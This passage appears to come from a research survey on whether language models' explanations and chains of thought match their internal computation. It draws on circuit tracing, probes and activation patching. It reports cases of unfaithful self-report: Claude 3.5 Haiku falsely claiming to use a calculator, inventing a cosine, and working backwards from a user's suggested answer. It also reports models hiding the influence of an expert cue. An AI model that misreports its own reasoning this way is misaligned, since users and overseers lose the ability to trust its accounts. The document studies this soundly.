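Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying. It learns to add because training adjusts its parameters whenever it predicts the wrong number, which favours any method that gets the right answer. Training doesn't require the explanation to match the method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that written explanations give a model no hints about how to do sums "in its head".

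This account is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The researchers traced how the model produced 95 and report no graph for the words "carried the 1". The same words could come from a memorised description of addition, from working through the sum again by the school method, or from faulty use of the original activations.

### One question and one transcript

"How did you get that?" can be a request to justify an answer or to describe how it was computed. A pupil who hears it from a teacher will usually show that the answer is right, and the school method is a good way to do so. If Claude 3.5 Haiku took the question as a request for justification, it gave a correct one and made no claim about its own computation. The request to be brief also favoured a standard description.

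The wording of the reply weakens this defence. The model wrote in the first person and past tense that it had added the ones and carried the 1, which most readers would take as a report of what it did. A reader who relied on that report would have been wrong about the method, however the model had interpreted the question. But the defence has some merit when judging whether the model could have described its method, because its answer to a different question doesn't show that it couldn't. A better test would be to ask explicitly for the process that produced the answer, and to allow the model to reply that it used an approximation or doesn't know.

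The evidence about explanations also consists of one reply to one question about one sum. The evidence about the method is much broader, since the researchers plotted the features over 10,000 sums and found the same kinds of connections across them. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, and this one shows that a model can give a fluent and mathematically correct account of a method that differs from the one it used. Anthropic makes a broader claim, that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies for mental arithmetic. Supporting that claim would require asking about many sums, using several wordings of the question, and counting how often the explanations mention estimating.

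A larger sample would need to include sums that distinguish between the methods. Adding 31 and 42 involves no carry, so a model with separate circuits for each digit could accurately describe its method as adding the ones and then the tens.

### Whether the two paths amount to carrying

A more philosophical objection is that the graph, even if entirely correct, doesn't contradict the explanation. Compare 36 + 59 = 95 with 32 + 53 = 85. The tens digits are the same in both sums, but the totals differ by ten because 6 + 9 passes ten and 2 + 3 doesn't. Any method that gets both sums right has to respond to this difference. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rough-size path does so, because 36 and 59 are nearer to 40 and 60 than 32 and 53 are. Perhaps "carried the 1" is a higher-level description of this, just as "the program sorted the list" is true of programs that work very differently inside.

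The problem with this defence is that the explanation includes an order of steps and an intermediate result, not just the claim that the ones affected the tens. A higher-level description like this is true only if something in the model plays the part of the intermediate result, so that changing it changes the answer as the description predicts. If the model carries, swapping in the carry information from 32 + 53, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 95 to 85.

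Dalton's attempts to move a carry this way in Olmo 3 mostly failed. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of locating such variables, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also looked for a carry in two-digit addition. They considered the possibility that the models don't have one.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a search of this kind can also succeed for the wrong reason. The searcher has to choose an alignment map, which is a rule that picks out which part of the activations to swap. A strict map only rotates the axes along which the activations are measured, while a general linear map can also stretch and tilt them. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but Sutter and colleagues found no carry in it using rotations. Using a restricted class of linear maps, only slightly more flexible than rotations, they found a candidate for the carry that passed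 the test, but they argue that it was spurious.

They explain the problem with a grammatical example. In ordinary English, the gender of a subject doesn't determine whether the verb is "is" or "are". But a model's activations may contain one direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" and another that pushes the next verb towards the plural. A map that combines the two directions lets the experimenter swap "gender" and change the verb, although the model never connects them. For a carry, the two directions could be one that separates sums with a carry from sums without, and another that raises the answer by ten. Sutter and colleagues call the artificial combination a parasite feature because it depends on two real directions.

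The defence of "carried the 1" becomes trivial if the choice of map is too generous. Earlier work that they cite found that arbitrary nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm. By that standard, every model that adds correctly carries the 1, but it also uses every other method of addition. A match is therefore evidence for a description only if the match could have failed.

The failed searches don't prove that there is no carry, but anyone who defends the explanation at a higher level needs to say what the carry is in the activations and what changing it should do. Nobody has done this for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

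### What circuit tracing can miss

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A tester who wants to check a particular explanation will therefore usually get no clear answer from the method. The published cases come from that quarter, so they are a biased sample of what happens inside the model, although this doesn't mean the addition graph is wrong.

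The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLPs has a normalised error of 21.7%, so some of the computation runs through error terms. Pruning removes more, and the researchers' simplified diagrams leave out still more. A graph is therefore much better evidence that a step exists than that one doesn't. The graph for this sum contains lookup features for 6 and 9, and changing them changes the answer. The absence of a carry from the graph is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use one, because the substitute could have failed to reproduce it.

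Copying the attention patterns creates another gap, because the graph includes the information that attention moved but not why the model moved it. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered B because a feature marked that option as correct. It didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. This is a serious limit for testing self-explanations, since many experiments with hints and biasing cues use multiple-choice questions.

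Labels can be wrong as well. When the researchers judged features only from samples of ordinary text, they mislabeled one of the lookup features for 6 and 9 as a feature for totals ending in 5. They saw the mistake in the plots of all 10,000 sums. Most subjects can't be plotted this completely, and the researchers ask how much worse their labels must be for something like a refusal to answer. Features may also be narrower than the concept a tester has in mind. The researchers found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

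In a broader check of the method, the researchers perturbed activations in the replacement and original models and compared the effects. These were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers, so long chains of features are less trustworthy than short ones. The paths in the addition graph are fairly short, and interventions on the original model support their main steps.

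Addition is about the best case for circuit tracing because the task is small enough to test completely, the answer is a single number, and anyone can work out what a given method of adding would produce. An explanation of a medical judgment would be far harder to check. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

### How other models add

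Other researchers have studied addition in open models with different methods, so their results help check whether the two paths appear only with Anthropic's tool. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) described a similar process before the Claude study. In its account, a model first approximates the total, then refines it by computing the remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, the last of which gives the final digit. MLPs mainly do the approximating and attention layers mainly compute the remainders, whereas the last-digit lookup in Claude 3.5 Haiku appears in the MLPs. However, the tracing method replaces only MLPs, so it could easily miss such computation in the attention layers.

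Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent numbers. They found that the activations for a number a fit a helix, or spiral:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry is a straight line that grows with the number. Each pair of cosine and sine terms places the number on a dial that completes a turn every T steps, and the matrix C maps all these values into the model's activations. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each dial, as if turning the hands of a clock:

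| Dial | 36 | 59 | Sum of angles | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° after a full turn | 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The dial for T = 10 is useful because neighbouring numbers on the dial for T = 100 are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring digits on the dial for T = 10 are 36° apart, so the same error would not change the last digit. Neither dial needs a carry. One gives the approximate total and the other gives the last digit, much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

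To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activations for the first number with a fitted helix, which has only nine values per number. This restored the score for the right answer about 86% as much as the real activations did. They suspect the model combines the two helices into one using trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate that step. The helix for the total also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they acknowledge that the helix method may be one of several the models use at once.

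Ameisen and colleagues consider the helix complementary to their own account, since their features look like high-precision and low-precision versions of the same calculation. But some of their features respond to totals that start with a particular digit, and a few dials can't describe those features well.

A third account is closer to the school method. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds of a three-digit answer. In one example, they gave the model 347 + 231 (= 578) but replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 (= 773). The model answered 573, with the last digit of the second sum and the other digits of the first. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted number in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the larger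 Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%, so other parts of the model must also contribute to each digit.

The researchers built those sums so that no column needed a carry. In a separate test, they took the units neurons' activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12 and so needs a carry, and put them into 347 + 231. The answer should become 582 if the units neurons passed on the carry, and 572 if they determined only the last digit. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582. Llama 3 8B seems to compute each digit in parallel and to handle carries somewhere else, so the explanation "I added the ones, then the tens" would be partly right for this model but wrong about the order.

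For the leading digits, the digit-circuit and rough-size accounts may differ partly in labels. A neuron that responds to totals from 900 to 999 detects both a rough size and a first digit of 9. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many neurons that seem to implement rules of thumb are fragments of digit circuits. Totals near a boundary could distinguish the two accounts. For example, 899 and 901 are almost the same size but differ in every digit, so a feature that responds to both is tracking size.

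The 2026 work on carries does find something like one. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the small model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers in 10,000 problems. The model writes the total from left to right, so at each column it needs the carry from columns it hasn't yet written. The researchers propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

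Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the total for the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. In 36 + 59, the ones column totals 15, so Φ for the tens column is 1.5 and the carry is 1.

If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly off, it makes mistakes mainly when Φ is close to a whole number. For example, it might estimate a true value of 0.98 as 1.02 and add a carry that doesn't exist. Qwen3-4B's errors did cluster near whole numbers and were typically off by one. Wen and colleagues could also read the carry potential from the model's activations with probes. As with Dalton's probes, this doesn't establish that the model uses the carry potential in its computation, but the pattern of errors is separate evidence that it uses something similar.

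If they are right, an explanation that mentions carrying would be more accurate for Qwen3-4B than for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Qwen3-4B would be making a single estimate from all the columns to the right and rounding it, whereas in the school method each column passes an exact whole number to the next.

| Account | Models | Source of the leading digits | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Estimated size of the total | None found |
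| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | A dial of 100 and a straight line | None needed |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Llama 3, Olmo 2, Gemma 2 | Separate neurons for each digit | Probably handled elsewhere |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Column total plus carry | Continuous estimate, then rounded |

In the first three accounts, a model can work out the last digit separately from the rest and at the same time. None of the four describes a model that starts with the ones digit and passes an exact carry to the left. The accounts differ on the leading digits, and some of that difference must come from the methods, since two of the accounts cover closely related Llama models. The tasks also differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to produce a two-digit total, while Qwen3-4B wrote out a long total digit by digit. A rough estimate of size is little help in finding the fifth digit of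 a ten-digit total.

The architecture allows explicit carrying. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes 46 small models of the same general type that researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic alone, with extra examples of long chains of carries. Many reached an accuracy above 99.999%, and interventions indicated that they calculate a carry for each column and combine these into carries that run across several columns. "I carried the 1" would be close to an accurate explanation of how these models add. To explain its own method accurately, Claude 3.5 Haiku would have had to say that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 and that the total was somewhere in the low nineties.

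## Checking whether written steps were computed

Suppose a model writes that the cosine of some number is 0.8, multiplies 0.8 by 5 and answers 4. If a tester changes the 0.8 to 0.6 and the answer changes to 3, the model used the written number. But the edit doesn't show whether the model calculated the 0.8, guessed it, or chose it because it leads to an answer the model already had. To distinguish these cases, researchers trace which features produced the number, or use probes to find when a value becomes readable from the activations.

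### A square root and a cosine

Lindsey and colleagues found all three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku by drawing attribution graphs.

In one problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph contained the step the model reported, and the answer came from calculating the square root of 64.

Another problem required the cosine of 23423 radians (about 0.755), which the model can't calculate directly. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without caring whether it is true.

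The claim about the calculator is false whatever the graph contains, but the conclusion that the model guessed is less certain, because the graph may be incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues mention that the model could have used general knowledge about cosines, which are most often close to 1 or −1. About 41% of angles have a cosine above 0.8 or below −0.8, although those values cover only a fifth of the possible range. A tester could look for a hidden calculation by asking for many cosines and checking whether the replies correlate with the true values, since pure guesses would not.

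In the last problem, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and gotten 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the user's answer (4 / 5 = 0.8). The features for 5 drew on both the prompt and the model's own phrase about multiplying by 5.

The real cosine gives 5 × 0.755 ≈ 3.78, so the user's 4 was wrong. But 0.755 rounds to 0.8, so a reader who checked the model's step to one decimal place would have found no error. The step misdescribes only how the model got the 0.8. Editing the step would probably not have exposed this either, because the model may well have used the written 0.8 to reach 4.

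### Suppressing the path and changing the suggestion

Lindsey and colleagues tested the backward path by suppressing its features in the original model. Suppressing any group of features weakened the groups that depended on it. Suppressing the features for "4 / 5 → 0.8" or for writing an 8 made the model less likely to begin the number with 8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the model's response away from 0.8.

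They also changed the answer that the user suggested, which requires no access to the model's activations. A model that calculates the cosine should write the same value every time, while one that works backwards should write a fifth of the suggestion:

| Suggested answer | Cosine if calculated | Cosine if worked backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.755 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.755 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.755 | 0.4 |
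| 7 | 0.755 | 1.4 (impossible) |

In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. When the researchers varied the suggestion in the square root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing. The model may therefore follow suggestions mainly when it can't calculate the answer itself. A useful further test would be to suggest 7 in the cosine problem, since reaching that answer would require a cosine greater than 1, which is impossible.

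Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. The behavioural test, which changes the suggestion, shows that the reasoning depends on it, but not how. The model might divide by 5, or it might start from a guess and adjust it. The graph shows the division, but it comes from a simplified copy of the model and covers a single prompt. It could also have missed a calculation of the cosine. The behavioural test makes that unlikely, because a model that relied on such a calculation would not have given a different answer for each suggestion.

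The researchers describe the example as somewhat artificial. They chose the prompts and had a clear guess about what they would find, whereas someone auditing a model may not know which step to suspect. They also couldn't explain why the model used the suggestion, because their graphs don't show what made it attend to the user's 4. They don't know whether unfaithful reasoning has a recognisable pattern that a tester could use to detect it automatically on other prompts.

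### When a value becomes readable

Tracing every step of a long chain of thought would take too much work, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method would have to improve before it could handle the thousands of words that modern models write. Probes take much less work. A tester applies them at each position in the text and notes where they begin to decode a particular value correctly. If they can decode the answer before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification for an answer the model already had.

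Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, did this for arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. A problem at the highest level is

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?

The model has to find C, then B, then A. Three worked examples in the prompt showed it how to write out the steps, including the lines C = 3, B = 5 and A = 6. Every value was a single digit, and most of the nine models tested solved nearly all the problems.

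The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every position and layer, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum appeared in both sets. For each variable v, they recorded the earliest position at which a probe on any layer was more than 90% accurate:

t*(v) = min { t : max_ℓ accuracy(t, ℓ, v) > 0.9 }

Here t is the position in the text and ℓ is the layer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B at the highest level:

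| Variable | Calculations needed | Best accuracy before the reasoning | Best accuracy during it | Line where accuracy first passed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% | C = 3 |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% | B = 5 |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% | A = 6 |

Each value became reliably readable only in the line that stated it, typically a few tokens before the number. The 18.1% for A is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit, since the same figure recurs for several other models. The 50.6% for C is well above guessing, so the activations contained some information about the simplest sum before the reasoning began.

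All nine models followed this pattern on a problem with two calculations. Before the reasoning, the probes read the final answer with at most 26.0% accuracy and the intermediate value with 28.9% to 67.4% accuracy. During the reasoning, both accuracies were above 93% for every model.

The models did not strictly need the written steps. When the worked examples gave only the answer, Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8% of the two-calculation problems. With these examples, the probes' best accuracy for the answer before the model began its reply was 40.8%, compared with 17.9% when the model was going to write out the steps. The model may do more of the calculation in advance when it has to answer without writing out the steps.

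### Swapping activations between two problems

To find out which activations the model used, Kudo and colleagues patched activations from one problem into another. For example, while the model solves A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3, where A is 6, they might insert activations from A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, where A is 7. The patch succeeds if the model writes 7. They patched one equation and four layers at a time, and kept the written text fixed.

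Patching the question had little effect on the final answer, while patching parts of the written reasoning often changed it. This is partly to be expected, since activations just before the answer will contain the answer however the model obtained it. The intermediate steps are more informative. In a problem where B = 2 + 3, the 5 in Qwen2.5-7B's "B = 5" depended on the line "B = 2 + 3" that it had just written, and hardly at all on the same equation in the question. When it later wrote "A = 1 + 5", the 5 depended on "B = 5" and not on "B = 2 + 3". The model had apparently added 2 and 3 once, when it reported doing so, and then read the result from its own text.

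This is good evidence that the model performed the written steps in these problems, though models from other families also showed a weak dependence on the question for "B = 5". It doesn't show how the model added 2 and 3. The worked examples had also prescribed every line of the reasoning, and a model that chooses its own steps has more freedom to write ones it didn't perform. Because the researchers kept the text fixed, the experiment also can't show whether early activations influenced what the model would have written.

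### Why an early answer may go unused

An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), concluded instead that models solve one-step sums before they start writing. Its probes read the intermediate value in the two-calculation problem with 99.7% accuracy before the reasoning began, compared with 50.5% in the 2026 version.

The drop is most likely because the 2026 version tested the probe only on sums that weren't in its training data. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two digits have a single-digit result, so a probe's training data can include all of them. The probe can then detect "2 + 3" in the activations and output 5 because it learned that label in training, even if the model hasn't added the numbers.

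A model may compute a value early without using it directly in its answer. The 2024 version tested this by replacing the activations from which its probes had read B with activations from a problem with a different value of B. When the model then wrote its own reasoning, its final answer changed to match the inserted activations in all 2,000 test problems. When the researchers instead supplied written reasoning based on the original value, the final answer followed the text in all 2,000.

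So the early activations affected the answer only through the model's written reasoning. Even that effect may not have come from a precomputed B. The researchers changed the last number in the equation for B and replaced activations at the end of that equation, so they probably replaced the model's record of that number. The model could then have copied the new number into its reasoning and added it there.

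*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap between what a probe detects and what a model uses. It broke a probe that separates true from false statements into features, then suppressed different groups of them in Gemma 2 9B. Suppressing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

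### Questions that need no written steps

On other tasks, probes can read the final answer before the model writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on yes/no questions and probed the last token before the reasoning. The score in this table is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would give 0.5. The results are for Gemma 2 9B:

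| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is the social behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is the sports statement plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does the conclusion follow logically? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did best where reasoning added almost nothing to accuracy and worst where reasoning added the most. This fits the arithmetic results, since a model can often recall whether a sports statement is plausible but has to work through a chain of sums.

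Cox and colleagues then added the probe's "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the models wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case, the model wrote the false premise that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer the researchers had pushed it towards. In others, the premises stayed correct but the conclusion didn't follow from them. The researchers added the direction at every token, including those of the final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly rather than by changing an early decision. They had little success flipping answers this way in the one reasoning model they tried.

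Larger reasoning models show the same difference between recall and calculation. In *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), probes read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at various points in their reasoning, while another model tried to identify the answer from the text alone. On general exam questions, the probes were accurate from the start, but the other model could identify the answer only later. On graduate-level science questions, both improved gradually. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to the general questions, the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. On a question about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

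Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. The term seems too strong for some cases, because a model may have a likely answer and still check the alternatives. An early final answer also doesn't show whether the model performed the steps it wrote.

### An answer or the next word

A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished the two using puzzles with several candidate answers. They examined the token just before a model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. One probe of Qwen3.5-4B's activations identified the candidate about to appear with 96.6% accuracy. Another, trained on the same positions to identify the final answer, reached 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

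This does not apply to every probe. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions with probes that drew on all the reasoning so far, and found the final answer much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task, positions and probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. Boppana and colleagues also used exam questions and probes of this kind. When they cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer, the results were much the same as with the probes, so their probe results probably don't come from reading the next word.

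The problem is more serious in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), where Li, Yang and colleagues tested nine models on seven sets of problems. They treated a model as committed to the correct answer once its activations at the end of a step gave that answer a probability above 30% as the next word. This measure agreed with whether the answer had appeared in the text on 61.9% of steps on average. They attribute 58.0% of the mismatches to models that had already settled on an answer but kept writing. But a model can settle on an answer without being about to write it, or be about to write one it will later reject. The researchers also define this kind of mismatch by how little the probability changes, so it may include steps where the probability stayed low.

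Their test of the text itself is more convincing. Replacing the written steps in this category changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so the models did not need those steps to reach the right answer, regardless of what the 30% threshold measures.

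## Testing whether the explanation draws on the computation behind the answer

Suppose an expert's opinion in the prompt leads a model to answer B, and someone then asks the model why it chose B. The model can arrive at the same explanation in two ways. It can draw on the activations from which it computed B, or it can work out, from the question and the letter B alone, what reasons a person might give for that answer.

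A tester can't tell from the transcript whether the explanation draws on the computation behind the answer. The expert's opinion may have shaped an explanation that never mentions it, and a model that does mention the opinion may only have reread the prompt. To find out, the tester has to change the activations behind the answer and see whether the explanation changes with them.

### A cue with a known effect

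Eftekharizadeh tried this in the September 2026 study of four small models. The models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions, once without a cue and once after the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. Their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

| Model | Rise in answers that match the cue | Explanations that name the expert |
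|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

For the internal tests, the prompt contained the question with its cue, the answer X, and the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The answer was fixed at X, so an intervention could change only the explanation. But this also meant that on questions where the model had resisted the expert, it had to justify an answer it hadn't chosen. The results combine these cases with explanations of answers it had chosen.

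Each question also had a twin in which the expert recommended a different wrong option, X′. Eftekharizadeh measured how far an intervention moved the probabilities for the explanation's first word towards those in the twin:

Δ = ((p* − p) · u) / ((p′ − p) · u)

In this formula, p is the list of probabilities with cue X, p* is the list after the intervention, and p′ is the list with cue X′. The list u contains the differences in log probability between the two cues, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A Δ of 1 means that the intervention had as much effect as rewriting the cue, and a Δ of 0 means that it had no effect in that direction. Even rewriting the cue had only a small effect on the first word, so the tests had to detect fractions of that small effect.

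There were three tests. Each can give a positive result for reasons that have nothing to do with the cue, so each needs its own matched control:

| Test | Result that looks like evidence | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Find the components that matter | A few components carry most of the cue's effect | Random components of the same kinds from the same layers |
| Patch states from the answer run into the explanation run | The explanation's first word shifts | States from a run with a different cue |
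| Edit a direction that encodes the cue | The explanation's first word shifts | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels |

### Finding the components that matter

To find where the cue acts, the tester disables or patches a model's components one at a time and ranks them by how much of the cue's effect depends on each. When Qwen3-1.7B computed its answer, the top 24 of its 476 components accounted for 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as matched random components did. This check used a different cue, but it showed that the method can locate a strong effect.

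In the explanation run, the top components initially accounted for 2.42 times as much as random ones. On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the minimum of 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. The effect was also too small relative to its variation between questions. Some components matter for producing any fluent text, and when the signal is this weak, they can rank highest even if they don't carry the cue.

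### Patching states from the answer into the explanation

The next test copied activations from the answer run into the explanation run. The first attempt, on 40 questions with Qwen3-1.7B, gave a Δ of 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of rewriting the cue. By itself, this looks like evidence that the explanation picked up the cue from the computation behind the answer.

But activations from a run in which the expert recommended the other option gave a Δ of 0.189. If the explanation were reading the expert's recommendation from the patched activations, opposite recommendations should have had different effects. Eftekharizadeh splits the result into two parts:

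general part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.192

cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 ≈ −0.003

Almost all of the effect came from patching in something, regardless of which option the expert had recommended.

Even the general part came from a mistake in the set-up. The patch had put activations from the words of the cue onto unrelated words at the same positions. Eftekharizadeh corrected this with a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". The corrected test found no clear effect of either kind. The difference between the two recommendations was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Eftekharizadeh calls the general part "clearly nonzero" in the main text, but reports it in the appendix as −0.005, with an interval that includes zero.

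A cue that recommended a nonexistent option did have a clear general effect, about ten times as large, but again had no cue-specific effect. A sufficiently unusual patch can change an explanation without giving the model any information about what caused its answer.

### Editing a direction that encodes the cue

The most targeted test first asks whether the activations encode which option the expert recommended. Eftekharizadeh modelled the activations h for question i with cue c as

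h_ic = α_i + β_c + noise

where α_i depends on the question and β_c on the recommended option. Subtracting a question's activations from its twin's removes α_i and leaves roughly β_X′ − β_X. On questions that played no part in the fitting, the estimated values of β explained 94% to 97% of the variation in these differences. The expert's recommendation is therefore easy to read from the activations.

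To test whether the explanation uses it, Eftekharizadeh took the direction v from β_X to β_X′ and erased whatever part of the activations lay along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

A second version of the edit replaced that part with its value from the twin. Both versions changed the activations at the position from which the model produces its answer, and the measurement came later, at the first word of the explanation.

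Two kinds of control direction went through the same procedure, a random one that resembled typical activations and one fitted again after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the expert had recommended. To pass, the cue direction needed a clear effect, and the controls had to reproduce less than half of it, even at the upper end of the uncertainty interval.

Erasing the cue direction had no effect in Qwen3-1.7B and an effect of about 0.0001 in Qwen3-8B, or 0.01% of the effect of rewriting the cue. The effect was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, with a Δ of 0.0028. This clearly exceeded the random direction's effect in all three repetitions, but the scrambled-label directions reproduced 61% to 76% of it with edits of similar size. A tester who used only the random-direction control could have concluded that the explanation used the cue.

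The scrambled control may be stricter than it looks, because erasing the scrambled direction may remove information the explanation depends on. Scrambling changes the labels but not the activations, so the fit still builds its direction from the real differences between twins. About 95% of the variation in those differences comes from which options the expert recommended, so the scrambled direction probably contains a mixture of real information about the recommendation. In two of the three repetitions, the correctly labelled direction also had a clearly larger effect than the scrambled one. Still, 0.0028 would be a very small effect even if all of it were specific to the cue.

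The two Llama models also illustrate that how easily a tester can decode information from a model is a poor measure of how much the model uses it. The cue changed the 1B model's answers less than half as often as the 3B model's, yet the fit explained 94% of the variation in one model and 95% in the other.

### A partial pass

Eftekharizadeh tested Llama-3.2-1B after the other three models, under the same rules, and it passed. Replacing the part of the activations along the cue direction gave a Δ of 0.00047. The scrambled directions reproduced 16% to 23% of that Δ, and the random directions 1% to 4%. Two problems make the pass hard to interpret.

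The edits differed in size. Every direction has a length of 1, but the size of a replacement depends on how much the twins differ along that direction:

edit size = |(h(X′) − h(X)) · v|

The edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones, because the twins differ most along directions fitted to separate them. If the effect grows in proportion to the edit, equally large edits along the scrambled directions would have reproduced roughly 40% to 65% of it, which is around the limit for passing. When the edit erased the cue direction instead, the edit sizes were similar and the model showed no clear effect.

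The other problem is that rewriting the cue changes both which option the expert recommends and whether the expert agrees with the answer being explained. That answer is always X, so an expert who recommends X agrees with it and one who recommends X′ contradicts it. The explanation may change only because of the disagreement, regardless of which option the expert prefers. A tester could compare two experts who both contradict the answer, but then neither opinion would be the one that led to it.

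Eftekharizadeh kept the result as a pass, because the rule had been fixed in advance, and reported both problems beside it.

### Why a failed test means "not established"

The results from the other three models don't show that explanations ignore the cue. The direction test changed one position in an early layer, which Eftekharizadeh chose because the cue was easiest to read there. The activations in that layer are probably still closest to the words of the prompt, but the explanation may use the cue elsewhere.

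The expert's sentence also stayed in the prompt, where the model could read it while it explained itself. An explanation might depend heavily on that sentence and barely respond to an edit elsewhere. Or the model might spread the cue's influence over several positions, or represent it in a form that a change along one direction can't remove.

The text of the explanations also doesn't show whether they draw on the computation behind the answers. In one repetition with Llama-3.2-3B, 1,987 of 2,010 measurements on the text were exactly zero. The models always wrote their most probable next word, so a small shift in the probabilities usually left the text identical.

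Eftekharizadeh therefore interprets a failed control as "not established" for the route tested. Passing the control isn't proof either, as the Llama-3.2-1B result shows. A convincing case that explanations don't use the cue at all would require interventions that cover the plausible routes and are sensitive enough to detect a known effect on an explanation. The study had such a positive control for the answer, but not for the explanation.

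### Injecting a concept into the activations

Anthropic's experiments, first published in 2025 as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put the cause directly into the activations, so the model can't find it by rereading the prompt. The researchers told Claude models that they could inject "thoughts", then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. On some trials, they added the list of numbers representing a concept, such as bread, to the activations.

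With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. In one example, the researchers injected the activations associated with text in capitals, and Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting at the start of its reply, before it had written anything it could have used to guess.

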